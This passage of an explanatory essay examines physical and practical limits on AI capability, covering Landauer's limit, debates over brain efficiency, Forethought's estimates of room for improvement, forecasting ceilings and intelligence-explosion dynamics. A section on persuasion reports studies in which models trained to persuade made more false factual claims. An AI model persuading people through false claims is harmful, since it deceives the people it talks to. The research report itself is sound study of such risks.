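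A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This limit is loose, and in notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in a US election. He still finds it a useful answer to the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects such figures to be far too high, because a nerve cell uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

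Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Replacing the numbers a and b with a and a + b erases nothing, since subtraction recovers b, so the limit sets no minimum energy loss for that step. Nobody has built a practical computer that works entirely in this reversible way. But according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on such computers, estimates that people have spent tens of millions of dollars on them over several decades, compared with trillions on ordinary computing. With so little research, the lack of a practical reversible computer is weak evidence that none is possible.

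Practical devices may also need much more energy than the minimum. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives tens of kT per bit as an ambitious but realistic aim for future chips. A chip using 40 kT per bit would use about 58 times Landauer's limit.

### Is the brain already close to the best possible?

If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could improve about a millionfold after matching it. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit, which would cap that improvement at about tenfold.

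Cannell reasons that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt, a tiny unit of energy, rather than the 0.02 that Landauer's formula gives. Nerve fibres and ordinary wires then lose about that much energy for each nanometre a bit travels. Synapses do something like an 8-bit multiplication by moving charged particles, and each multiplication takes about 100,000 of them because the particles are noisy. Cannell estimates that the brain's wiring needs a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses about the same, compared with the roughly 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

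*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A machine that erases a bit can recover most of the energy used to represent it. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's figure is about 6,000. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

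Steven Byrnes explains the energy losses in today's chips differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch, so engineers put 500 millivolts on the wires too, although 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit reliably. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage would cut it by a factor of about 500,000. Engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch to do this. Byrnes considers this very hard but not impossible, and some of the devices exist as laboratory demonstrations.

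A participant in a prize contest about the dispute pointed out that an ordinary cable already uses less energy than Cannell's limit allows. A certain coaxial cable 100 metres long could carry 160 billion bits a second, by the standard formulas for noise, and lose about 0.9 watts. That is roughly 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. The contest's organiser, a layman who had given a talk on Cannell's view, writes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he became much more sceptical of it.

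Cannell replied that he had meant the limits of conventional computers and should have said so. His claim is therefore a barrier for one family of machines, like the barriers for the laser method, and not a lower bound for all machines. Byrnes would say it doesn't hold even for conventional computers, since his low-voltage wires are ordinary wires.

Papers by researchers who study the brain differ just as widely. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's power for computing and communication at only 1.26 times its Landauer limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies of about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit of visual information, some 17 million times the limit. The first paper treats each new stretch of a nerve cell's electrical signal as erasing the one before, which implies almost 10^21 erasures a second, whereas the blowfly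 figure counts only information about what the fly sees. Deciding how close the brain is to the limit requires knowing how much of its activity another machine would have to reproduce, which nobody knows. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), thinks it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit.

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, it wouldn't set a ceiling on AI capability, because a machine can use more power. A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

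*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that superintelligence will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than humanity has available. The argument is about present-day chips, and the paper accepts that superintelligence is possible in principle. Its example is the supercomputer Frontier, which performs about 8 × 10^10 operations per joule. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second would take about 12 kilowatts, and the world generates enough electricity for more than 200 million such machines. The paper's conclusion therefore assumes that superintelligence needs vastly more than 10^15 operations a second.

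### Forethought's orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the total room for improvement in AI. It measures this in effective compute, which rises tenfold if people use ten times as many chips, or if better software gets the same result from a tenth of the computing. Forethought published the paper as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

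| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software, up to the brain's efficiency | about 5 | Brain estimate and an assumed size for GPT-6 |
| Software, beyond the brain | 4 to 10 | Largely guesses |
| Chips, with current technology | about 2 | Estimate by Epoch AI, a research group |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 in all | Physical law and a guess about erasures |
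| More chips, powered from Earth | about 5 | Electricity use and available sunlight |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | about 9 more | The Sun's total output |

The software estimate assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. At Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, the brain would reach that total in about 32 years. Forethought extended the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assumed that training GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, would take 10^29 operations. If an operation in the brain is equivalent to one in training, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for software to improve by that factor.

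AI could also go beyond the brain, because people spend little of their time studying, learn from poor data, and have brains that evolution had to fit inside a skull. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the further gain at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Davidson says he got many of the numbers by asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and he agrees that the real uncertainty is wider than his range. Adding the previous five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12. Using Carlsmith's whole range of 10^13 to 10^17 instead of his middle figure would widen the total to 7 to 17.

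Forethought uses Landauer's limit to estimate how energy-efficient chips could become. An operation on two 8-bit numbers leaves one 8-bit result, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If future chips needed 40 kT per bit, the possible improvement would be only about 4.7 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could raise the limit.

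The same conversion puts the minimum power for Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second at about 30 microwatts. A brain uses several hundred thousand times as much. By this estimate, Cannell's critics are right by a wide margin, but only if 10^15 simple operations a second can replace what the brain does.

AI chips use perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000. Capturing all the Sun's light would multiply it by another billion.

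The total is about 32 orders of magnitude, but it combines different kinds of evidence. Landauer's limit and the Sun's output are ceilings. The gap between GPT-6 and the brain shows that at least that much improvement is possible, if the estimates behind it are right. The gain beyond the brain is a guess that could be far too high or far too low. The total is therefore not a ceiling, and Forethought accepts that the true limits for software and chips may be higher. It also notes that progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits, for example because of diminishing returns or regulation.

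### What past rates of progress can show

Researchers have estimated how fast better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated a halving time of eight months for language models, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, which means the computing needed halves about every six months.

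Late in 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gains had come from. Earlier estimates implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The team removed individual inventions from small models, measured how much worse the models performed, and added results from other papers. Together, these explained a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Small models therefore improved far less in those years, and no single rate of progress applies at every size.

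At Epoch's rate, an improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years, or 17 to 47 years at the ends of the interval. But we can't infer from the rate whether that much improvement is possible, because efficiency would have doubled every eight months whether the limit was a factor of ten or a factor of a trillion away. A slowdown doesn't show where the limit is either. The best known bound on the matrix multiplication exponent stayed near 2.37 for 36 years, and the exponent turned out to be at most 2.25.

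### Why a better exponent need not help AI

The October result doesn't necessarily make AI much cheaper, even though AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* describes the constants in its explicit algorithm as "enormous". GPT-3 used many matrices with 12,288 rows or columns. At that size, n³ is only about 1,170 times n^2.25, so any constant factor above that cancels the whole saving.

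OpenAI's claimed lower bound matters little in practice at such sizes either. Engineers can also avoid it altogether by using less precise numbers, skipping parts of the network or designing networks that need fewer large products, so it wouldn't limit systems built in these ways.

The improvements that reached AI training did not involve the exponent. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut training time by 1 percent. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide the matrices into pieces that suit the chip's memory, which leaves the amount of arithmetic about the same. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more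 than that.

### Ceilings set by the task

For some tasks, more computing stops helping beyond a certain point. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no program can ever beat one that already plays perfectly. A future program could still win more games against people by steering them into positions where they tend to make mistakes.

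Chance sets a similar limit on forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance given everything anyone knows, a forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.21 on average, and nobody can do better. One who says 60 percent will average 0.22, so near the limit a real difference in skill barely changes the score.

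But this limit depends on the information available. A new opinion poll might raise the chance to 90 percent, and the best possible average score would then be 0.09. A forecaster who reads more, or infers more from the same facts, can predict some of what looked like pure chance to everyone else. This makes it hard to know how much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. Suppose, as a simplification, that they double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would then give only about 20 more days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow even faster, and Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that no improvement in measurement could extend detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks. Forecasts could still improve within that limit. In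 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast model beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of the measures tested, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this kind of argument to make two testable predictions. They think that in many areas most of the remaining error is due to chance, and that people are already close to the lowest possible error. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

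The Forecasting Research Institute uses a test called ForecastBench to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It extended the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting contest on the website Metaculus.

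Neither result contradicts the prediction, and even a tie would be compatible with it, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect the models to stop improving near the level of good human forecasters. The informative evidence will come after the models catch up. If their scores then level off, chance is probably what limits them. If their scores keep improving, human forecasters were further from the limit set by chance than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

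The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., preprint, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If these results hold up, trained people were far below the ceiling for this task.

The result doesn't refute the exact prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Donors may think the cause is worth the money. A fair test would need a choice that people regret or would reject on reflection, which is hard to study ethically. Still, the result weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. Chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast an election, but there is no obvious similar limit on how many people a good conversation can persuade.

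An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, suggests where some of the advantage comes from. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive models included many factual claims in their answers, but they also made more false ones. An honest canvasser may therefore have a lower limit on persuasiveness than a system trained only to persuade.

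### No proved limit is not unlimited room

Mathematicians have not proved any useful ceiling on AI capability in general, but this is not a reason to expect progress without end. People sometimes treat it as one, which is the reverse of Kolmogorov's mistake of taking the lack of a known faster method as evidence of a limit. If the November preprint is right, the specialists who expected a matrix multiplication exponent of 2 similarly read too much into the lack of a proven limit.

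Any given computer has a limit on how well its software can perform. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so one of them is the best at any particular task. This doesn't show whether the limit is just above today's systems or far beyond them, but it does mean that a formula in which software improves without end on fixed hardware must fail at some point.

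Such formulas are common in models of AI that improves itself. If capability doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, it becomes infinite after two years. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, growth still accelerates, but the times add up to more than any fixed number of years, so capability is finite at every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that people have neglected the slower kind. It also stresses how long each round of the feedback loop takes. For example, if AI needs at least a month to build a better version of itself, it can make at most 24 improvements in two years, and capability stays finite over that time if each improvement is finite.

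Technologies often reach practical limits well before fundamental ones. Intel expected the design of its Pentium 4 processor to reach about 10 gigahertz. No law of physics ruled this out, but the chips ran too hot, and the line never got past 3.8 gigahertz. Processors kept improving in other ways, mainly by doing more things at once, but a forecast that extrapolated clock speeds towards a distant physical limit would have been wrong within a few years.

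More effective compute may also increase ability less than it seems to. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05. If that continued for 12 more orders of magnitude of compute, which is far outside the data, the loss would fall only to about a quarter of its starting value. It can't reach zero, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. Small reductions in loss have sometimes come with large gains in ability, so this doesn't show that the extra compute would be useless. But nobody has a reliable way to convert an increase in effective compute into an increase in ability, and a trillionfold increase in compute doesn't mean a trillionfold increase in ability.

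Even very capable AI systems would need more than thinking to change the world, including experiments and construction. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* considers it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts, but questions whether many such systems would lead to science-fiction technology within a couple of years. If experiments and construction take up 20 percent of a research project's time, making the thinking instantaneous speeds up the project only fivefold. Better thinking might also reduce the number of experiments needed, which would increase the gain by an amount that depends on the field. A mathematician may need no experiments, while testing whether a drug prevents heart disease over ten years still takes ten years.
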